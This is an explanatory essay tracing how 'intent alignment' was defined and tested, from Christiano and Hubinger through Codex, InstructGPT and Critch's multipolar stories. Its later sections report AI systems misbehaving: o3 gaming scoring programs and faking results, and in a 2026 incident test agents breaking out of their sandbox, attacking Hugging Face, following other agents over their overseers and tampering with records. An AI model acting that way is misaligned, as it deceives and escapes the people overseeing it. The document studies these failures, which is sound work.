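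Iterated amplification and debate are two ways to build such a teacher. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a human picks the winner. This works only if judging an argument is easier than making one and exposing a lie is easier than telling one.

Amplification had shaped the 2018 definition, but on the map it is one small branch far below intent alignment. Researchers with no interest in amplification can find their own work elsewhere under that heading. Value corruption does not fit under intent alignment on the map and would have to go under competence or coping with impacts.

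### Requests and goals

The map left the phrase "what *H* wants" ambiguous. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo asked on the Alignment Forum what to call an AI that tries to achieve *H*'s goals, whether or not *H* wants it to. His question combines the distinction between trying and achieving with the distinction between what *H* wants from the AI and what *H* is aiming for in life.

For example, a student asks an AI to write her French essay. She is taking the class because she wants to speak French.

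| | What she wants the AI to do | Her own goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI tries** | It tries to write a good essay (intent alignment) | It tries to help her learn French |
| **The AI succeeds** | She hands in a good essay | She learns to speak French |

Ngo suggested that the two columns might correspond to Bostrom's distinction between a genie, which carries out commands, and a sovereign, which pursues broad aims on its own initiative. One person who replied proposed "goal alignment" for the AI that tries to teach her. Another contrasted intent alignment with "outcome alignment", meaning that the AI's effects are good, but thought this term would not separate alignment from capability, because almost any research that makes AI more capable could help it achieve better outcomes.

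Another reply treated the right-hand column as a special case of the left. The student might want the AI to work out her real goals and pursue them, and an intent-aligned AI would then do so. This fails if she only wants the essay, because an AI that insists on teaching her is overruling her. Christiano had used "wants" too inconsistently for his usage to settle which reading was right.

### Hubinger's tree

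On 9 November 2020, Hubinger (2020) tried to organize the terms in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. He drew another tree, but its arrows are implications, so solving the problems at the bottom solves the ones above. Impact alignment is at the top and concerns what an AI does rather than what it is trying to do.

His definitions use two more terms. The base objective is the measure that training optimizes. The behavioral objective is what the trained system appears to be optimizing, meaning the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behavior.

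| Term | Hubinger's condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The AI takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The best possible policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned |
| Capability robustness | It does well on its behavioral objective even in unfamiliar situations |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned |
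| Objective robustness | The best possible policy for its behavioral objective is also acceptable by the standard of the base objective |
| Inner alignment | The same holds for the internal goal of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve something |

The implications run as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inner alignment} &\Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}\\
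\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}\\
\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a hospital trains a robot to carry blood samples to the laboratory. Its reward has no loopholes, so a robot that always scored perfectly would do nothing objectionable. The laboratory has a blue door in every training building, but in the new hospital the laundry has the blue door. The robot quickly carries the samples to the laundry without breaking any.

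The robot is not impact aligned, because the samples are lost. It is capable, since it does very well at its apparent objective of taking samples to the blue door. It is not intent aligned, because perfect pursuit of that objective would also lose the samples. The reward was sound, so outer alignment holds and objective robustness has failed. If the robot searches for routes to blue doors, it is a mesa-optimizer and inner alignment has also failed. If it has only learned habits, inner alignment doesn't apply.

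A different fault would put the failure elsewhere in the tree. If the hospital had rewarded the robot whenever a camera could no longer see the samples, the robot could have earned a perfect score by hiding them in a cupboard, and outer alignment would have failed. If the robot had headed for the laboratory and got stuck at an unfamiliar kind of door, only capability robustness would have failed. Christiano's two stories divide similarly. In his comments, he described the first as a problem of specifying goals and traced the deadly outcome in the second to inner alignment.

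Hubinger's version of intent alignment differs substantively from Christiano's. It refers to what people in general would judge bad rather than what an operator wants, and it does not require the AI to be trying to help. An AI whose only objective is to take no action would pass Hubinger's test, because the best policy for that objective harms nobody, but it would not be trying to do what anyone wants.

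A reader also noticed that the post at one point defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, and Hubinger changed it. The same reader asked how powerful an AI the definition assumes. A weak robot that wants to win at chess just makes good moves, but a much stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's reference to the best possible policy suggests that the objective has to be safe at any level of ability, which is more than Christiano asked of a well-meaning assistant.

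Another reader tested the tree with the example of a well-meaning scientist who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. She is intent aligned but causes a catastrophe, so according to the tree she must lack capability robustness. But she may be excellent at her job, and it is hard to say in what sense her abilities failed. Shah expected objectives and abilities to improve together, with no clear line between them, as models got more data and computation, so he preferred a less sharp division than Hubinger's. Kosoy had raised a similar doubt about the 2018 definition, and it still applied to Hubinger's more exact terms.

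### Carlsmith's substitute

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report, used Christiano's map but based its argument on a property other than intent alignment. It examined the claim that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power, with permanent results. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of this at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

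Carlsmith began, like Christiano, with the broad challenge of making AI go well, and narrowed it to making systems behave as their designers intend. He stressed that Christiano meant intent alignment de dicto, which he thought people sometimes overlooked. He called intent alignment a promising route to that goal but chose not to focus on it exclusively.

Carlsmith defined misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from a problem with the AI's objectives. If an AI tries to make money on the stock market but loses money because of a bad prediction, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned. Christiano suggested a complication, which Carlsmith recorded in a footnote. If the AI is wrong about which stocks will rise, and nobody can correct it, its owner would be better off if it tried to lose money. In that sense, even an AI that is trying to make money is trying to do something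 its owner doesn't want. Carlsmith concluded that calling this AI aligned depends on a commonsense view of the goals and abilities people had in mind, and he did not expect a perfect definition.

In his terms, a fully aligned system never misbehaves in this way on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. Neither has to share its designers' values completely. For example, a cleaning robot does not need to know its owner's taste in romantic partners, and it can shut down or ask for help if something unplanned happens.

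Carlsmith then narrowed the requirement again, because most misaligned behavior could not end civilization. He imagined an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of them. This may do a lot of harm, but the AI isn't hacking into other computers or resisting the engineers who come to fix it. His requirement was practical PS-alignment ("PS" stands for power-seeking), which a system has if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on the inputs it will actually receive. The grid AI can meet this requirement, although it fails Christiano's.

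This suits an argument about catastrophe better than intent alignment does. People can assign probabilities to premises about what AI systems will do in the world without deciding whether a system that merely obeys is really "trying" to help. It also allows for more remedies, because designers can limit an AI's abilities or control the circumstances it meets, as well as work on its objectives. Boxing, which Christiano's definition had left out, counts again as a way of meeting the requirement.

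The disadvantage is that a system can count as practically PS-aligned only because it has not yet met a situation in which it would seek power. Dai had complained in 2018 that alignment seemed to depend on a system's situation, and Carlsmith built that dependence into his definition. He still considered it at least a red flag if an AI would seize power from its makers in some possible circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise.

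Narrowing the subject to power-seeking is reasonable only if problematic objectives often lead to it. Carlsmith argued that they do in AI systems that plan and understand the world well, because power helps with almost any goal. He cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The reward depended only on who could see whom, but both teams learned to grab and lock movable blocks and ramps. The agents were simple and weren't trained to avoid taking things, so the experiment is weak evidence about advanced systems that developers train to behave well.

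Carlsmith also considered an AI that has bad objectives but never thinks of seeking power to achieve them. Training might produce such an AI, since developers will punish the power-seeking they can see. But he thought it would have to do a "delicate dance", understanding exactly how power would help it while consistently ignoring that fact whenever it made a plan.

### Christiano narrows the problem again

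In 2021 Christiano began to concentrate on a smaller problem, low-stakes alignment, in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters very much. If a model does badly in a new situation, its developers can collect more data and retrain it before the mistakes add up. This removes much of the difficulty of keeping a model reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The main task left is the outer half of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on.

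Eliciting latent knowledge, his main subject by the end of that year, is hard even when the stakes are low. If overseers don't know that someone has tampered with a camera, they will reward the model for what the camera shows, no matter how often they retrain it. Unlike the 2018 definition, this problem can be stated without the words "trying" and "wants".

He still used the broader label when explaining the purpose of the work. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he first said "alignment" and then, to be more specific, "intent alignment". He guessed that failures of alignment make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He suggested the analogy of a world with ten bad employees for every person. People could not easily fire them, because nobody else could do the work as efficiently and the employees might by then control the means of replacing them.

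Christiano also described risks that the label did not cover. One was that AI might speed up history so much that a nuclear war comes within a few years instead of a few centuries. People might blame AI for that war, much as they could blame the industrial revolution for nuclear weapons. The risk outside alignment that he feared most was that AI would influence people as they worked out what they want, and they would become the wrong sort of people. They would be content with the result, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. This is close to the value corruption that Dai had described in 2018. Christiano still classified it as a separate problem, but he thought it resembled alignment in one important way, because humanity would not get many tries at either.

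## Testing language models for intent misalignment

Christiano's definition did not include a way to test whether an AI met it. The definition concerns why an AI acts as it does, and he had admitted that "trying" was vague when applied to a machine. Researchers who wanted to run experiments on existing systems needed something they could count, so they started with behavior.

### Behavior and intent

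In November 2018, seven months after Christiano's post, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently framed the problem in similar words. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), they asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The intentions here are the user's, and the agent only has to act in line with them.

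The two framings differ on the assistant who buys *H* oranges because the store pays a commission. The assistant's behavior fits *H*'s intentions as long as *H* wants oranges, but Christiano does not count the assistant as aligned. Leike and colleagues also thought better performance could make an agent more aligned, because a competent agent is better at avoiding unsafe situations, whereas Christiano's definition leaves ability out.

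In their method, reward modeling, a reward model learns from the user's feedback which results the user likes, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to score well with the reward model. Shah was arguing against this definition-optimization split at about the same time. The method assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that people can often judge a result more easily than they can produce it, as a diner can judge a soup without knowing how to cook it.

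Leike and colleagues expected that anyone who understood the reward model would know what the agent was optimizing for, and so whether its intentions matched the user's. That is true only if training makes the agent pursue what the reward model rewards. Getting training to do this is the problem researchers later called inner alignment. Leike and colleagues considered one agent with one user, and left aside whose preferences an agent should serve.

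In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, called the 2018 DeepMind question the behavior alignment problem and Christiano's question the intent alignment problem. Like Shah, they treated intent and competence as the two parts of right behavior, and they saw a good reason to solve intent alignment first.

Kenton and colleagues examined what could go wrong in the output of language agents, which are systems that act only by producing text. Faulty training might lead such a system to write harmful content, exploit loopholes in its objective, or deceive and manipulate people. The researchers studied behavior rather than intent because nobody knew how to express an AI's intent mathematically, and it was unclear whether the systems of 2021 had any. Asking a system what it was trying to do would not be enough, because people wouldn't know whether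 to trust the answer.

They did mention a way to discuss a machine's goals without finding them inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as an agent with a goal whenever doing so predicts its behavior well. On this view, experiments on behavior can be evidence about intent. OpenAI tried such an experiment a few months later.

### The Codex test

OpenAI made Codex by further training a language model on public computer code so that it could complete programs. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) discussed whether Codex was aligned. They began with Christiano's definition but found it ambiguous for a model like Codex. Because Codex had learned to predict how code continues, they thought it was better described as "trying" to continue its prompt (the text a user gives it) than as "trying" to help.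 If so, Codex would be expected to follow confused code with more confused code, even if it could write good code.

They turned this into a test. A model is intent misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer output A, and both of these conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of giving A.
2. The model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

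Suppose a tutor gives a pupil the wrong answer to a sum. If the tutor can't do the sum, he is incompetent. If he can do it but thinks the pupil asked for a typical mistake to practise correcting, he may have misunderstood. If he can do the sum and can tell that the pupil wants the right answer, he fails the test for intent alignment.

Chen and colleagues also counted a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, a little further training or a change to its internal workings would bring out a hidden ability. Success at another task that requires the same ability counted too.

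The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. The bugs were common mistakes, such as counting one item too many, and the code would often run without errors but give a wrong answer. The researchers then asked Codex to solve each of the 158 problems after showing it three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

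Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the instruction reduced the difference only slightly. With no examples, Codex also did significantly worse than it could. The gap between correct and buggy prompts grew with model size. Chen and colleagues concluded that this kind of misalignment would probably persist or get worse as developers scaled models up.

The larger models still wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out. In a hypothetical case, a small model solves 10% of the problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 32%. The gap is 2 percentage points for the small model and 8 for the large one, but both solve a fifth fewer problems after seeing bugs. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that larger models are more easily misled by buggy examples.

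The evidence for the two conditions was also uneven. The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. But nobody tested whether it could tell when a user wanted correct code. Chen and colleagues inferred that it could, because they assumed it would easily learn to detect the instruction with some further training.

They considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused the model. In that case Codex would not be misaligned, because it could not have done better after seeing them. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, since Codex had seen plenty of poor code in training. *Inverse Scaling* also describes the result as imitation. Buggy code is often followed by more buggy code in the training data, so a model that predicts this data well will reproduce the bugs.

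This explanation fits the one Chen and colleagues gave, but it makes the word "trying" seem less necessary. They had inferred what Codex was trying to do largely from what its training rewarded, an inference Christiano had rejected as too simple. Because their test counts hidden abilities, it can also treat carelessness as misalignment. If an assistant has *H*'s shopping list but forgets to look at it and buys apples instead of the oranges *H* wants, the test can count the assistant as misaligned because it was capable of finding out what *H* wanted. Christiano would say that it made a mistake.

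### Whose intent InstructGPT followed

OpenAI next tried to make GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict text from the internet, act in accordance with its users' intentions. These included explicit intentions, such as an instruction to write a story, and implicit ones, such as wanting the model to be truthful and avoid harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cited the 2018 DeepMind paper for this aim. Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI, was a co-author.

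They hired about 40 contractors to label data. The labelers wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these. The labelers then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

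An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers with high scores, and called the results InstructGPT.

The main measure of success was how often labelers preferred one model's answers to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

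These figures don't separate motivation from competence, because labelers may prefer an answer for either reason. But when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with well-chosen examples, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, so GPT-3 won about twice as often as before. GPT-3 could already give better answers, but did not do so by default. The Codex test is meant to detect this kind of hidden ability, and finding it here suggests that part of the improvement came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

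Ouyang and colleagues were unusually explicit about whose intent they had measured. The labelers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted, and could guess wrong. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who answered their questions about difficult cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had mostly joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

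A customer's wishes can also conflict with those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its website for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their method could align a model to a particular group for a particular purpose.

Labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, but during training they had put helpfulness to the user first. As a result, InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues thought this obedience was perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. But it is not a failure of intent alignment if the operator is the user, because the model did what the user asked.

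"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reported that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data recovered most of this loss. Aligning the model in this sense took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, but the method aimed only to produce answers that people preferred.

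### Asking the model

Models of 2021 and 2022, such as Codex and InstructGPT, mostly completed a piece of text. By 2025, models were carrying out long programming tasks and could describe in some detail what a user wanted, so researchers could directly investigate the condition that Chen and colleagues had mostly assumed.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that recent models often cheated on its tests. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In one task described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the OpenAI model o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 returned an answer the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

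METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks and in over 30% on another. On one task, it eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program in the second set, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder.

After o3 planned to cheat on one of these tasks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said its conduct was what the user intended. METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere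 from about 48% to 85%.

This is stronger evidence than the Codex experiment, because o3 itself identified the behavior as unwanted. It may not have been able to write a program as fast as the score required, but it could presumably have done better by making an honest attempt or reporting that it had failed. A user would prefer either to a fake result.

Kenton and colleagues warned against trusting a system's account of its own aims. That worry is weaker here, because o3's answer reflected badly on o3. A bigger problem is that METR asked only after o3 had made its plan. People often see that they have done something wrong only when somebody asks, so the answer shows that o3 *could* recognize cheating, but not that it did so while planning. The Codex test requires only that ability, whereas Christiano's definition depends on what guided the model when it acted.

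A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can help fill this gap. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built an automatic classifier to detect reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR's staff read the 15 most suspicious cases and found that o3's reasoning about cheating largely matched the plan it described in its answer. So the cheating was often deliberate in the sense that o3 planned it, although o3 could plan to exploit a scoring program without thinking that the user would object.

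Other possible explanations are that the model treats such a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, or that it has learned a habit. METR pointed out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so it was probably repeating something that had earned rewards in training. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read answers that did not exist, which looks more like a habit than a response to the situation.

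*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes four small scenarios in which behavior resembling reward hacking by Anthropic and OpenAI models depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. This sensitivity makes it less plausible that the behavior comes from a single, stable motive, although rewording the prompt had little effect in the task METR tried.

### The Hugging Face incident

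In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

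Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the correct codes, obtained by cheating, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

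In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had not acted with malicious intent and might not have considered the work cheating. The reasoning published in August casts serious doubt on the second suggestion for many of the models. METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to its goal.

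Both parts of the Codex test therefore seem to apply. Many agents could tell that OpenAI did not want the attack. They probably could have behaved better too, since some agents refused to take part and a few tried to stop others. A model is also capable of better behavior if changing its prompt and surroundings brings that behavior out. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software used with its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

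### What the agents were trying to do

It is harder to say what the agents were trying to do instead. METR found that some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, in order to give the group useful information. Some of these agents already believed that they could no longer score, so they had less to lose. Even so, the simplest answer, that each agent wanted only a high score on its own task, does not explain why they ran the experiments.

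OpenAI looked for causes in training. During one of the training runs that led to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thought this might have contributed to what happened in July. It also thought unauthorized communication had grown out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. These causes do not rule out a motive, since a model would also acquire a motive through training, but they could equally produce a collection of habits with no single aim.

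Some agents may have been confused about whose wishes counted. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. If the first agent believed that someone in charge had approved, Christiano might call its action a mistake. But it had just worked out that the task did not permit the attack, and it had no good reason to think that another agent could change the task.

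The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. This resembles Dai's example of an AI that hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, where the AI's reason for covering its tracks matters most. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in such tampering, and that about 7% successfully altered small parts of their records. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scoring system, not people.

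Deceiving a scoring system is less alarming than plotting to escape human correction, but it is not innocent. The operator uses the scoring system to find out whether a task has been done, so an agent that deceives the system also deceives the operator, whether or not it thinks of it that way. An agent trying to do what OpenAI wanted would have reported that its task was impossible.

The investigation had important limits. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not question the main model themselves. Their scope did not include how the behavior had arisen in training, so the evidence about that comes only from OpenAI. METR had argued that investigations of such incidents should examine this question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

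An agent's written reasoning only partly records what produced its behavior. The agent might write that an action is unethical because such remarks are common in its training data, and the remark might not affect what it does next. Even then, it would be hard to describe the agent as trying to do what OpenAI wanted. There is good evidence that many agents were not intent aligned in this setting, but much weaker evidence about what aims they had, or whether they had stable aims at all.

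Passing such a test would also prove less than failing it, because Chen and colleagues proposed only sufficient conditions for misalignment. A model that meets none of them may still have other aims that the test did not bring out. OpenAI responded to the incident partly by training models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely. This training may well work, but METR had warned in 2025 that penalizing detectable cheating may also teach models to cheat more subtly and to leave the cheating out of their written reasoning. Researchers would then lose the evidence that made the July agents comparatively easy to understand.

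What the agents had done was reason enough for OpenAI to act, whatever their motives. After the incident it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The motive matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem. Clearer instructions may be enough if a model overlooks the limits of its task, but they may change very little if it notices those limits and goes ahead anyway, as o3 seemed to do in 2025.

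## The objection that obedient AI systems can still fail together

OpenAI's agents were not doing what OpenAI wanted when they attacked Hugging Face, so the incident falls within the problem that Christiano defined. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Russell's center in Berkeley, argued in 2020 and 2021 that most of the danger from AI lies outside that problem. In his view, many AI systems could each serve their own operators well and still together cause a catastrophe.

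### Who delegates to whom

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how AI could lead to human extinction and described 29 directions of research that might make this less likely. They sorted the directions by how many people or institutions hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it. Farmers who water their fields from the same river could be in any of the four situations:

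| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | Single/single: a farmer has an AI that runs her pump | Single/multi: a farmer has separate AIs for her pump, her tractors and her accounts |
| **Several people or institutions** | Multi/single: the farmers share one AI that divides the water | Multi/multi: each farmer has her own AI, and they all draw on the same river |

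Christiano's definition has one *A* and one *H*, so it describes single/single delegation. *H* can be a group, but then "what *H* wants" assumes that the group has settled its disagreements.

Multi/multi delegation can go wrong even if every AI does what its operator wants. Suppose ten farmers share the river. Pumping extra water earns a farmer $3,000, but it lowers the river, which costs each of the ten $500. A farmer who pumps extra is therefore $2,500 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each of them ends up with

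$$3{,}000 - 10 \times 500 = -2{,}000$$

dollars. Making each AI more devoted to its own farmer does not change these sums. The farmers need an agreement, and some way to enforce it.

Twelve of the 29 directions concern single/single delegation and only four concern multi/multi. Critch and Krueger did not say which directions mattered most, but Critch did five months later.

### Critch's ranking

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much further work in each would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. He also recorded how neglected he thought each area was in 2020 and the simplest situation to which it applies, with "zero" meaning that no human need be involved.

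| Area | What it studies | Simplest situation | Helpfulness (of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models reach their outputs | Single/single | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | How to hold AI systems and their makers to account | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can combine many people's preferences | Multi/single | 7 | 5 |
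| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness | How to avoid treating groups of people unfairly | Multi/single | 6 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | How to do a task without collateral damage | Single/single | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several learning systems behave together | Zero/multi | 2 | 4 |
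| Preference learning | How machines can learn what people want | Single/single | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How systems can cope with unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 3 |

The scores do not simply rise with the number of people and machines involved. Interpretability can concern one person and one AI, but it shares the top score because rival institutions and countries can trust one another more easily when people can inspect AI systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores only 2 because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

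Preference learning, which includes the reward modeling behind InstructGPT, shares the bottom score. Critch thought alignment research in general was also unhelpful for preventing extinction, although he considered it educational. Companies will pay for this research anyway, because they cannot sell an AI that ignores its users. Progress in alignment also lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties about their use.

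In the comments, Christiano questioned Critch's assumption that a product has to reach a fixed level of reliability before it is released. Under that assumption, better research leads to an earlier release, but the product is no more reliable at release. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. For example, a company might release a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. If the product scores 60 for reliability and 30 for speed, and nobody improves its reliability, the company waits until its speed reaches 40. If alignment research raises its reliability to 70, the company releases it sooner, with its speed still at 30, and the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

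Critch replied that reliability matters so much in such decisions that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct. Neither man offered data. A commenter called Nisan pointed out another assumption, that any product good enough to pass a company's own tests and avoid immediate lawsuits is also aligned enough not to end the world. If that assumption is false, alignment research does more than bring the release forward.

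Christiano also thought Critch had left out the standard argument for working on alignment. Critch had mentioned that alignment could serve as a metaphor for governing AI as a whole, or that people could use aligned AI to police the world, which he considered too close to a takeover. Christiano argued more directly that without alignment, AI systems may compete very capably for things nobody wants, and that developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do.

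Critch wanted researchers to prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning public pressure for AI to have certain effects or avoid others. A bank can say that a demand for fair lending software is impossible to meet if the method is ten years away, but that excuse is harder to make if the method already exists. Critch therefore valued research that shows in advance that a reasonable demand can be met.

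He also had an argument about scale. Society will hand tasks to AI systems an enormous number of times, so even a tiny risk each time adds up. For a 55% chance that a million such events all pass safely, the chance *p* that any one of them is safe must satisfy

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55, \qquad p \approx 0.9999994$$

The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that any one failure would be disastrous. Most failures are not disastrous, and people can often correct them. Still, testing a single AI in isolation is not enough to assume that a million copies will be equally safe.

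### The production web

Several readers wanted to see how such a catastrophe might happen. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), published on 31 March, contains stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any one person or machine causing it. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors are involved.

The main story is about a "production web" of automated companies. The right-hand column of the table below assumes that a company's owners want to earn profits they can use, have some say in what the company does, and stay alive.

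| | What happens | Are the AI systems doing what the owners want? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. Soon it manages their staff directly. | Yes |
| 2 | Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others automate too. | Yes, though the owners might prefer that everyone slowed down |
| 3 | The automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. Software and robots replace most of their workers. | Yes, as far as the owners can tell |
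| 4 | Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose track of what they are doing. | Doubtful, because the owners lose track too |
| 5 | Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. | No, if the software could explain and doesn't |
| 6 | The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. | No |
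| 7 | The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out. | No |

Critch changed the details in other versions. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. The fastest version, which takes about two years, begins with software that negotiates deals for a new digital currency and ends with factories that build more factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out.

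All the versions end the same way, because the pressure to produce more, faster, remains no matter which company gives in to it first. Critch called such a process robust and "agent-agnostic". He compared it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than keeping him alone away from the restaurant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who worked on the concept with Critch, explained that the structure of a market can account for such a failure better than any one firm's choices can.

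Critch thought the two views of the story were compatible and that each suggested a remedy. One is to give every AI a strong preference against harming humanity, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary.

### "Why wouldn't an aligned CEO sit down with the board?"

Kosoy and Christiano both objected that the story is about misaligned AI. Kosoy wrote that the management software isn't aligned with its users' goals. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine had that goal. A company with aligned software would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could. But the company in the story would at some point have to use its resources against its owners' interests, and he wanted to know which decision that was.

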